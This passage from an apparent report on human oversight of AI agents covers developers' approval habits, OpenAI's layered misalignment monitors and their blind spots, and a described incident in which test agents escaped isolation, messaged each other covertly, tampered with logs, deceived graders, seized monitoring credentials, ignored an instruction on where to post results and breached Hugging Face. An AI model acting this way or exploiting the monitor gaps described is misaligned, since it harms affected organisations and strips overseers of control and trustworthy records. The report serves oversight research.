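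Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the study relied on the developers' own accounts rather than on observing their work. A year later, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a broader group of 203 developers. The questions covered seven types of action, including reading secret files, running destructive commands and using the internet. Sixty-four per cent said they often approved at least one type without close review.

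Developers who closely reviewed most or all of an agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of this group, 61 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

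Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more prompts, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more unreviewed approvals, for six of the seven types. The reason is not clear from the survey. These developers may be more honest about their habits, or may have safeguards elsewhere that make a prompt seem less important.

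Of the developers, 83 per cent said that agents reduced their workload, but 63 per cent found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The most demanding activity was reviewing code that the developers had not written.

People may also overestimate their own care. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily found the fault when it made a check fail, but when the faulty code passed the checks, they often missed it and remained highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others misread evidence of it. A dangerous approval prompt resembles these hidden faults because it looks like the other prompts and nothing has failed yet. Yan's participants likewise reported a strong sense of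 control under all three arrangements, including the one that let most of the unrequested actions through.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem will grow because overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over.

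According to one account, an AI agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can examine them. Users are also trying to get their own work done, so they fall back on quick judgements, such as whether an explanation sounds fluent. Because the agent does the underlying work, users practise it less and gradually lose the knowledge they need to notice mistakes, which makes their approvals less reliable. If a company uses those approvals to train or evaluate its agents, it may reward them for explanations that are easy to approve instead of actions that deserve approval.

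Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people might adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that a tired user may not read them and that a wrong explanation can lead to misplaced trust. Another objection is that better training will produce agents that need no supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this, and that training on the preferences of inattentive users could make matters worse.

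There is good evidence that developers skim and approve actions they have not examined. The evidence that people lose skill by overseeing agents is weaker. Much of it comes from developers' own accounts of losing focus or from other settings, such as early work suggesting reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. The decline in Anthropic's experiment happened within a session, so it concerns attention rather than lost expertise.

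Inattention and lost skill would also call for different remedies. A developer who has stopped reading prompts can start reading them again right away, but one who no longer understands the system may read every prompt and still approve a dangerous command. To find out whether skill is being lost, a company could plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands over a year and tell some developers in advance when to expect one. If the warned developers also became worse at finding them, inattention alone would not explain the decline.

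### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

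The provider must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under the same article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires the organisation using a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

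These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). A general coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can delete files, so most of the approval prompts that developers answer fall outside Article 14.

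Where Article 14 does apply, an approval prompt would give the overseer the power to stop an action, but that may not amount to effective oversight. Anthropic's testers had the same power and stopped about one in seven dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind barely address whether a person can realistically follow them at each decision. A provider could test this by planting dangerous actions and counting how many the overseers stop, but Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate.

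## People who interpret the flags of AI monitors

A company that trains and tests AI agents runs too many of them for anyone to approve each step. It can instead let the agents work and have an AI monitor check what they do. An AI monitor is an AI system that examines the behaviour of people, machines or other AI systems and issues an alert, called a flag, when something looks dangerous. Unlike most approval prompts, a flag means that a detector has found something, and a person then has to work out what it is, often after the agent has acted.

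Much of the public detail comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, agents the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring.

### From transcript to flag to person

An agent's transcript contains its instructions, its commands, the results and often its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that examine the transcript before a person responds.

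Suppose an agent that should be testing a program starts searching the computer for passwords. Layer 0 of OpenAI's monitoring system consists of activation probes, small classifiers that detect worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI designed the probes to catch as many risks as possible, even if they produce some false alerts. If the probes flag the search, a second model, layer 1, checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test.

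If the second model also flags the activity, an investigative agent takes over at layer 2. It can read the whole history, look up the purpose of the test and run code in an isolated environment. It might discover that the task included finding a password left in a file, so the monitored agent's search was harmless. For sensitive work, Diario TI's *OpenAI* describes a layer 3 that compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. That person reads the evidence, judges what the monitored agent was doing and decides whether to stop it or call in others.

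OpenAI also sends layer 1 a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes pass as harmless, to find out what the probes miss. If they missed ten real cases, the sample would have about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one. With about 45 misses, that chance would be 90 per cent. The sample should therefore reveal a common kind of miss but could easily overlook a rare one. Some of the most important activity skips the probes and goes straight to layer 1, including the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's most advanced models (training that rewards successful attempts at a task).

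### What is harder than in a cockpit

A cockpit alert uses a few words to report a fault that engineers have foreseen, whereas an AI monitor's flag may refer to days of work by an agent. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 7,500 words in half an hour, which may be only a small part of the transcript. Most reviewers will have to start from the monitor's own summary, even though part of their job is to check the monitor's judgement.

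A reviewer who reads only the flagged action can be misled. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that took part in a public contest to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around restrictions on outside access, then posted the results on GitHub. A reviewer who saw only the upload and the contest's instructions would think the model had done as it was told. To recognise the problem, the reviewer would also need to see OpenAI's instruction and the hour of attempts.

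Reviewers also have no agreed list of faults, so they may disagree about whether an agent did something wrong even when they agree on what it did. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says that agents can behave in new ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It was still developing a framework to define which behaviour requires escalation. Even a familiar category such as cheating can be hard to apply. Most of the cheating that OpenAI found in training involved looking up answers on public websites or in older versions of a program, but users often want agents to find shortcuts.

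Some judgements also require knowledge of the agent's field. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients. When a monitor flags a possible breach of the rules, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent's decision was defensible or discriminatory, and experience of sorting alerts quickly is little help with that.

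A model's intent is often unclear too. In another of OpenAI's cases, a model's commands kept hanging, and it issued one that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop. That command timed out before taking effect. An engineer trying to clear a fault might have typed the same command as a saboteur.

A model's chain of thought can help people interpret flags, an aid that operators diagnosing a failing hydraulic pump don't have. OpenAI found that the models in the Hugging Face incident were very explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the software grading their work. But the reasoning may become less useful as models change. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its chain of thought. Semafor's *Astra kicks off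 AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that Astra seems to do less of its thinking out loud, so researchers have less to interpret.

An agent, unlike a broken pump, can also interfere with the record of what it did. The models in the incident sometimes tried to erase or alter their logs. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed what its graders and monitors ultimately saw, and that it found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. However, the agents obtained credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. A person reading a flag may therefore have to consider whether the evidence is complete.

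### What is easier

Someone reviewing a flag can reread the record, search it and ask a colleague for a second opinion, whereas a pilot has to interpret a stall alert while the aircraft is falling. After the incident, OpenAI used automated reviews to search millions of old transcripts for similar behaviour, with the advantage of knowing what to look for.

The company can also often pause the work, which pilots can't do in flight. For its long-running agents, OpenAI built a monitor that pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the agent continue if the flag was false. A false flag then delays the work and takes some of the user's attention.

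Pausing an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. OpenAI quickly withdrew the model's upload to GitHub, but other contestants had already seen the method and went on to use it. Pausing can also be expensive if the flagged agent is part of a large training run, which gives the staff a reason to hesitate.

### The alerts before the Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, but the agents should not have been able to reach the internet. Some of them reached it anyway, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face while looking for material to help them solve the test.

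OpenAI's technical report describes three alerts from its own systems:

| Date | What set off the alert | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A scan of the internal network | Agents in an ExploitGym test were leaving each other messages on a shared service and using it to move through the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The shared service had stopped working | Someone had gained administrator control of it | Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
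| 19 July | Unusual requests connected with the service's access roles | The activity came from ExploitGym tests, and evidence found the next day linked the agents to the Hugging Face breach | Staff stopped the tests, then shut down the models involved |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board about a month before the June alert, and had also seen agents reach the internet without permission.

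The June alert was true, and staff noticed it, investigated it and traced it to the right test. In Mumaw's five steps, the response failed at understanding the finding or choosing what to do about it. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice to let the test continue. Perhaps scanning a network looked normal in a test of hacking ability, so staff took it for the kind of benign trigger that security analysts describe.

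On 5 July staff treated the problem as a compromised service and did a good deal to repair it. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but the information did not reach those leaders before the tests resumed. Agents were on the internet again by the early hours of 8 July.

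It is unclear whether stopping the test in June would have prevented the breach. The agents had gained administrator control the evening before the alert, and in July they used a different flaw. Stopping one test would also have left other agents running. Halting all such tests until someone had explained the messages would probably have done more, and the best time to do that was before the restart on 7 July.

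The incident is poor evidence that staff had too many alerts. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how many others they received in those weeks, or that they were overloaded. Diario TI reports that the company had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in these tests, so in one respect there was too little monitoring. The alerts came from more general security and monitoring tools, which could detect a network scan or a failed service but did not check for signs of the agents' goals.

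The response on 19 July was also slow. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of a machine and created a new administrator account. OpenAI's timeline doesn't show when a person first looked at the alert, so the delay could have been in noticing it, understanding it or deciding what to do.

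### Pausing unless the flag is false

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) set out a new rule. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams if it finds that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

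In June the test went on because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, staff should stop the work unless they have a good reason to let it continue. If this rule had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, staff would have had to pause the work by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. However, that alert may not have qualified, because it reported unusual requests rather than a clear breach.

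It makes sense to require near certainty that a serious flag is false before dismissing it. If a breach does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless pause, pausing is the better choice whenever the chance that the flag is real is more than about 1 in 1,000. Few people could reliably tell a 1 in 500 chance from a 1 in 5,000 chance after half an hour with a transcript, so a fixed rule, like the one pilots follow for collision-avoidance commands, may work better than asking them to estimate it.

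The rule's effect depends on which alerts staff count as false. The scan in June happened, so on a strict reading the alert was true and the test should have stopped. But a responder who thinks a scan is acceptable in a hacking test may call the same alert a false positive and let the work continue. That responder would be treating a nuisance alert as a false one, which would weaken the rule. The framework OpenAI is developing could help by specifying behaviour that requires a pause even if the responder sees an innocent explanation.

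The word "conclusively" also sets a high standard. Like the security staff whom Moosmann and colleagues tested, an experienced responder may judge a transcript correctly without being able to justify the judgement. If the company applies the rule strictly, it will pause some work that its staff correctly believe to be safe, but accepting their intuition would weaken the rule's protection against a breach that looks familiar.

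### How quickly people can intervene

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. For its most advanced training runs, the company is also moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart, according to NDTV Profit. If each stage took as long as these targets allow, 90 minutes could pass between an agent's action and a pause: 30 before the next check, 30 before the alert and 30 for staff to decide.

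Agents can do a lot in that time. On 11 July, a Hugging Face server's credentials appeared on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the server first returned confidential data. At its slowest, the new process would not have prevented this, but it would have limited the damage.

In September, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation. By comparison, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen.

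OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July with its new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first got out, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that this is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check of it.

The replay also shows only when an alert would have gone out, not what its recipients would have decided. The June alert came two weeks before the breach, and staff let the test continue. A fuller exercise would send the replayed alert to responders who didn't know it was a drill and record whether they paused the work in time. Anthropic used a similar approach when it planted dangerous commands among approval prompts.

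OpenAI says it is building a way to stop a test automatically if the people it pages don't respond. This would help when nobody sees an alert, but not when somebody misjudges one. Staff who decide to stop the work also need a quick way to do so, and OpenAI's *Safety* news page for November 2026 announces a system called Control Room for tracking and stopping AI workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* says that a run "stops" if staff can't clear the flag, but OpenAI says it expects the teams to pause it, so someone still has to act.

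### The load from false pages

Whether people can follow the 30-minute rule depends on how often they get false alarms. OpenAI's August post doesn't give the number of runs OpenAI monitors or the share of its flags that are false, so the following figures assume one million runs a day. A run is one agent's attempt at one task. The last column assumes that one person from each of the three teams reviews every page.

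| False pages | Pages a day | Longest review time, one person per page | Longest review time, three people per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million runs | 1 | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 1 per 100,000 runs | 10 | 5 hours | 15 hours |
| 1 per 10,000 runs | 100 | 50 hours | 150 hours |

Five hours a day is manageable for a large company, but the pages won't arrive at convenient times. If one person is on duty around the clock and each page takes the full 30 minutes, that person is busy 21 per cent of the time. About one page in five will arrive while they are still dealing with an earlier one, and the new page's 30 minutes may start before anyone reads it.

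Handling 100 pages a day would keep about two people busy at all hours. According to the standard queueing formula for several people sharing a queue, almost half of the pages would have to wait with three people on duty, and about 7 per cent with five. Keeping five on duty day and night takes at least 21 full-time staff, or three times as many if every page needs someone from each team.

Even the middle row would require very good monitors. Catching 90 per cent of real breaches with a false-page rate of 1 in 100,000 requires a d′ of about 5.5, if the usual bell curves apply that far into their tails. The log-in monitor in the earlier examples had a d′ of 3. Several layers together could do much better than any one layer if their errors are largely independent.

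If one real breach occurred each month, responders who got 10 false pages a day would clear about 300 of them for every real one. At 100 a day, they would clear about 3,000. The rule partly counteracts the cry-wolf effect by requiring proof, but it can't ensure that tired staff look hard for evidence against their first impression.

A false page can also stop an entire training run, which may include 100,000 attempts at tasks. With one false page per 100,000 attempts, the chance of at least one during the run is about 63 per cent. If staff fail to clear one false page in five within 30 minutes, the chance of a needless pause is about 18 per cent. With one false page per 10,000 attempts, the chance of a needless pause rises to about 86 per cent. Managers would then have a strong incentive to raise the monitor's threshold or accept weaker proof that a flag is false.

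These calculations assume that pages arrive independently, but a real breach may involve many agents at once. After the July alert, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. If 100 cooperating agents each set off a separate page, reviewing them one at a time could take 50 hours. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of interacting agents. The 30-minute rule helps in such an alarm flood because staff can pause the work before they have understood every flag.

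### What AI companies publish about their monitoring

Companies have published more about how much computing power their monitors use than about how much work the monitors create for people. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The Next Web points out that OpenAI hasn't said what share of its total computing it monitors, so the estimate can't be converted into a number of transcripts or flags.

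According to Diario TI, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every test and every environment where a model can use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also monitors all internal use of its coding agent, Codex. This wide coverage reduces the risk of another unmonitored test like the one in July, but even a low error rate may produce many false flags.

When OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that it judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and the company has since adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI doesn't say how many actions were caught or missed, or how many interruptions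 there were, so readers can't tell how often false flags interrupted users.

Other companies have given fewer details. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Google DeepMind published a roadmap in June 2026 for monitoring its internal agents, and that Google expects containing and overseeing agents to become increasingly costly. They also report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of monitors from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the first check flags. Those monitors look for outputs that break Anthropic's policies, which is a different task from spotting an agent that has escaped its test environment. The saving is in computing power and gives little indication of how many flags people have to read.

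An outsider would need to know how many pages responders receive a day, what share of those pages concern something real, and how long people take to decide, in order to judge whether responders can cope. As with approval rates, results from planted tests would be even more informative.

### Reading many flags as a trend

People don't always have to judge flags one by one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that the company tracks flags for misaligned behaviour throughout reinforcement learning and uses them in deciding whether to continue or change a run. A rise in the number of flags can reveal a problem even when most of them are false.

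Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless attempts. In a batch of 100,000 attempts, it issues about 1,000 false flags, a number that usually varies by only about 30 either way by chance. If the model then starts attacking its test environment in 200 attempts per batch and the monitor catches them all, the total rises to about 1,200. Someone reading flags at random would find that five in six were false and might lose interest, but a graph of the total per batch would show an increase far too large to be chance.

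The graph shows only that something has changed. The rate of false flags may rise because the company has given the model new tasks, such as security tests in which ordinary work looks suspicious. Somebody still has to read a sample of the transcripts to find out why the rate changed. A single serious breach also won't show up in the trend, because it adds only one flag to a thousand.

In its reviews after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched old transcripts and found an earlier warning sign. During one of the training runs that produced the main model involved, agents had probed parts of their environment that they should have left alone, and they did so more often as the training went on.

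## Ways to reduce the alerts that reach a person

Engineers were reducing unnecessary alerts long before anyone monitored AI agents. A system can delay an alert, suppress it, merge it with others, rank it, or pass it to another machine for a second check. Each method can also delay or hide a real event, so the number of alerts it removes means little unless someone also counts the real events it misses.

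### Delays and dead bands

Many unnecessary alerts come from a reading that hovers near its limit. The simplest remedy is to delay the alert until the reading has stayed over the limit for a set time. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second, and random noise pushes one harmless reading in ten over the limit. Without a delay, the operator gets about 324 alerts an hour, because a new one starts whenever a high reading follows a normal one. If the system waits for five high readings in a row, the rate falls to about one alert every 31 hours.

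The delay also postpones warnings of real faults. If a fault puts nine readings in ten over the limit, the system without a delay issues an alert after about one second on average, and the system with the delay takes about seven. This trade-off is worthwhile for a slow leak but not for an aircraft close to the ground.

These figures hold only if each reading is independent of the last. Real noise often affects several readings in a row, as when a patient lies on a sensor for half a minute, and a delay then removes fewer false alerts. A delay can also remove many true alerts, as a 30-second wait would have done in Drew and colleagues' intensive care data.

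A dead band uses one limit to start an alert and another to end it. A heart monitor might start its alert at 130 beats a minute and end it only when the rate drops below 120. If a patient's heart rate keeps drifting across 130, the nurse gets one long alert instead of a new one at every crossing. But the alert stays on after the patient has started to improve. And if the rate climbs to 160 while the alert is active, the monitor doesn't start a new one. A second limit at, say, 150 would fix that but add one more alert.

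### Suppression by phase and place

During a take-off run, a crew may have only seconds to decide whether to stop, so a message about a minor electrical fault can wait until the aircraft is climbing. The aircraft's computers work out the phase of flight from measurements such as speed and height, and a suppression rule holds back alerts like this one until the phase changes.

A rule that silences alerts fails if its assumptions are wrong. On Air France Flight 447, a rule based on airspeed silenced the stall alert during a real stall.

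Systems can also suppress alerts by location. In the early hours of 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747, flew into high ground while approaching Guam in rain. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, 228 of the 254 people on board died. The island's radar facility had a minimum safe altitude warning, which alerts air traffic controllers when an aircraft is too low. It had produced so many nuisance alerts that staff had restricted it to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. That ring covered less than 4 per cent of the area within 55 miles and excluded the approach to the runway, which lies much closer in.

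The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) traces how the warning came to be inhibited. Staff prepared the change in March 1993, and it took effect in February 1995. They reportedly meant it to last only until somebody found a better answer to the nuisance alerts, but investigators found no record of the agreement. An evaluation of the facility in July 1995 noted that the warning was inhibited. The next version of the software, in use from April 1996, kept the setting.

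The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* describes a simulation of the flight with the restriction removed, in which the system issued an alert about 64 seconds before the crash. The investigators found that this was long enough for the radar controller to call the tower, the tower to warn the crew, and the crew to avoid the ground (reproduced in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings*, 2022). They named the restriction as a contributing factor. The probable cause they gave was the captain's poor briefing and flying of the approach, and the other crew members' failure to monitor him effectively.

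The alert might not have saved the flight. The aircraft's own ground-proximity system was making callouts, and the first officer called for the crew to abandon the landing, but the captain did not react properly. The controller would also have had to believe the alert. The FAA restored the warning with adjusted settings 17 days after the accident, and it still gave an average of 18 nuisance alerts a day. At that rate, controllers would have received about 16,000 nuisance alerts between February 1995 and the accident, and they might easily have mistaken the alert for Flight 801 for another.

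Still, the adjusted system would have given the controllers a chance. Those 17 days also suggest that a less drastic remedy was available all along.

A suppressed alert is hard to notice because operators also get no alert when nothing is wrong. After the Guam accident, the FAA recertified the warning at all 193 sites that had it and found one, at Fayetteville, North Carolina, where nobody had adapted the settings to a new radar. Test flights at 23 sites then revealed a previously unknown inhibited area at Florence, South Carolina. An expiry date on the Guam setting would at least have required someone to review it.

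### Grouping by cause

When one fault sets off many alerts, software can replace them with a single message about the cause. The software needs a list of which failures cause which others, and the engineers who built the system have to provide it.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consideration for Alerting* (2013), a compilation of FAA rules and guidance, recommends combining alert messages when the combined fault calls for a different procedure from the individual faults. For example, losing two hydraulic systems requires a different checklist from losing either one, so a single message about both directs the crew to the right checklist, while two separate messages might lead them to the wrong one.

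Grouping is riskier when the software doesn't know the cause of the alerts and relies on timing. For example, a rule might merge every alert that arrives within ten minutes of a pump failure. An operator who normally gets 15 alerts an hour will receive an average of 2.5 unrelated ones in that time. The rule will usually group some of these with the pump failure, and the operator may not look at them until the pump is working again.

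Boeing has a new "synthetic" system for the 737 MAX that estimates the angle of attack from other data. It is meant to prevent the burst of alerts that a faulty angle-of-attack sensor caused in the 737 MAX accidents. According to Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026), the upgrade will inhibit erroneous warnings, and the company will fit it to both new and existing 737 MAX aircraft. A Boeing pilot quoted in Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) says it also greatly simplifies the long checklist that pilots now follow after a fault in the angle-of-attack system. However, a wrong estimate could suppress a real stall alert.

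### Ranking by urgency

Ranking alerts doesn't reduce their number, but it shows the operator which to deal with first. It matters most when two alerts call for opposite actions. *Design and Evaluation of an Integrated Avionics Alerting System* (Dorneich, Ververs and Good, 2001) quotes a report from a crew climbing out of LaGuardia airport in cloud. At about 1,000 feet, the collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to descend. The crew descended, and at 900 feet the ground-proximity system began repeating "too low, terrain". For a while both warnings played at once. The captain decided that a possible collision with another aircraft was better than a certain one with the ground, and resumed the climb.

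Both alerts were valid, but the two systems had no way to rank one above the other. EICAS and ECAM rank alerts about the aircraft's own equipment. Dorneich and his colleagues at Honeywell, which makes cockpit electronics, designed a counterpart for dangers outside the aircraft, called Alerting and Notification of Conditions Outside the Aircraft (ANCOA). It collects alerts about traffic, terrain, weather and matters such as closed runways, resolves conflicts between them, and sorts them into three levels.

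| Level | When it applies | How the pilot receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Time-critical | The crew must respond within 60 seconds | A voice naming the danger and the action, with red text and an arrow on the main flight display |
| Tactical | The danger is 1 to 10 minutes away, or further off but certain | A repeating tone and yellow text |
| Strategic | The danger is more than 10 minutes away and uncertain | A single tone and light blue text |

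Nine pilots tried a prototype in a simulator and rated it on a scale from 1 to 7. They liked the arrow on the flight display (6.5) and found it easy to tell an alert's priority (5.8). They complained that the message area became cluttered and that distant weather appeared in the same list as immediate dangers. Sounds that were supposed to come from the direction of the danger scored only 2.6, but the software had the loudspeakers' positions wrong, so that score doesn't show how well the idea would work.

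*Integrating Critical Information on Flight Deck Displays* (Ververs, Dorneich and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment in which 12 professional pilots each flew 12 scenarios by hand, usually in poor visibility over mountains. In some scenarios, the pilots could overlay traffic, terrain and weather on a single map. In others, they had to switch between the three and view one at a time.

| | Separate displays | Combined display |
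|---|---|---|
| Button presses per scenario | 17.6 | 12.2 |
| Workload score | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Time to silence the alert | 6.5 s | 7.8 s |

With the combined display, the pilots had less to do and felt less burdened. Ververs and colleagues think the pilots silenced the alert later because they looked at the map first. But the combined display did not consistently help them identify or resolve a danger faster. Giving each type of danger its own sound and icon made little difference. In scenarios with a single alert, the pilots did equally well with either display.

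Some of the drop in button presses occurred simply because people using separate displays have to press a button to switch between them. More importantly, the experiment compared ways of showing information, not ranked alerts with unranked ones. It supports putting related dangers on one map, but it doesn't measure how much ranking would have helped the crew over LaGuardia.

The ranking of alerts also has to change with the situation. The pilots in the first study pointed out that wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, is more urgent near the ground than at altitude. In the submarine system that Conklin and colleagues propose, the operator's workload also affects which alerts get through. While the crew is evading a torpedo with no outside connection, the system would hold back low-value security alerts. During a routine communications window, when an intrusion is more likely and the crew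 is less busy, it would show more. Conklin and colleagues warn that operators could become complacent about whatever the system handles for them, so their design stores every withheld item for audit and sometimes makes the operator review one. They have not yet shown that their workload estimate predicts how well people review alerts.

### Alerts that state their own likelihood

An ordinary alert shows only that the evidence has passed a threshold, while a likelihood alert also shows how strong the evidence is. For instance, the hypothetical log-in monitor could divide the alerts from its strict threshold into three bands by score.

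| Label | Thefts | False alerts | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24 | 100 | 1 in 5 |
| Medium | 23 | 900 | 1 in 40 |
| Low | 29 | 9,000 | 1 in 310 |

The company's staff could find nearly a third of the detected thefts by examining about 120 alerts. They would have good reason to take a "high" alert seriously, which they never had when the list was undivided. The monitor detects thefts no better than before, but it now reports information about each alert that it used to discard.

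However, the low band contains more thefts than either of the others, and busy staff will learn to skip it. The share of real alerts in each band also depends on the base rate. If thefts became ten times rarer, only about 1 in 43 "high" alerts would be real, and staff who still expected 1 in 5 would soon stop trusting the label.

Evidence that people benefit from such labels is mixed. Wickens and Colcombe tried a three-level alert in their traffic experiments and found no advantage over the ordinary two-level one. The pilots could check each alert at a glance, so they had little need for a label. Labels might help more where each check takes twenty minutes.

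### What the rules require

US certification rules and guidance set no maximum number of cockpit alerts. Under the material in the U.S. Department of Transportation compilation, conditions that don't require the crew's awareness should not generate an alert, and designers should use as few alert sounds as necessary. According to one passage, every sound in a cockpit may follow a consistent design philosophy and yet "the number of alerts may be unacceptable", but the passage doesn't define an acceptable number. The closest thing to a limit on bursts of alerts is the requirement that alerts remain intelligible in all foreseeable conditions, including when several occur at once.

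After the 737 MAX accidents, Congress set legal requirements for crew alerting. Since 27 December 2022, *Title 49* of the U.S. Code has barred the FAA from certifying a new type of airliner unless its alerting system distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories, and helps the crew prioritise their actions and respond to system failures. A related provision requires manufacturers to base their assumptions about pilots' response times on tests, analysis or other technical evidence.

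The alerting requirement does not apply to applications made before 27 December 2020, so it does not cover the 737 MAX. Congress instead required specific changes to that aircraft. According to the FAA, they include the synthetic angle-of-attack system and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed alerts, or the equivalent. The shutoff would have let the Lion Air crew stop the control column from shaking, but it would also let a crew silence a true stall alert that they wrongly believed to be false.

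The deadlines run from the certification of the 737-10, the longest model. One year after that, every new 737 MAX must have the changes, and after three years nobody may fly one without them. The Federal Register (2025) still described the 737-10 as a proposed design in December 2025, and Boeing was finishing its flight tests in July 2026. The FAA (2026) certified a smaller model, the 737-7, on 3 August, after a review that included crew alerting.

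Congress chose to require airliners to rank their alerts rather than have fewer of them. An airliner with 1,000 different alerts could comply with the law if its system sorted them and helped the crew decide what to do first.

### Automated reviewers

Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code replaces most approval prompts with an automated reviewer. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, as do edits inside the user's project. A model judges the rest in two stages. It first answers yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it considers the same evidence again, reasoning step by step.

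Anthropic tested the design on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it should not go.

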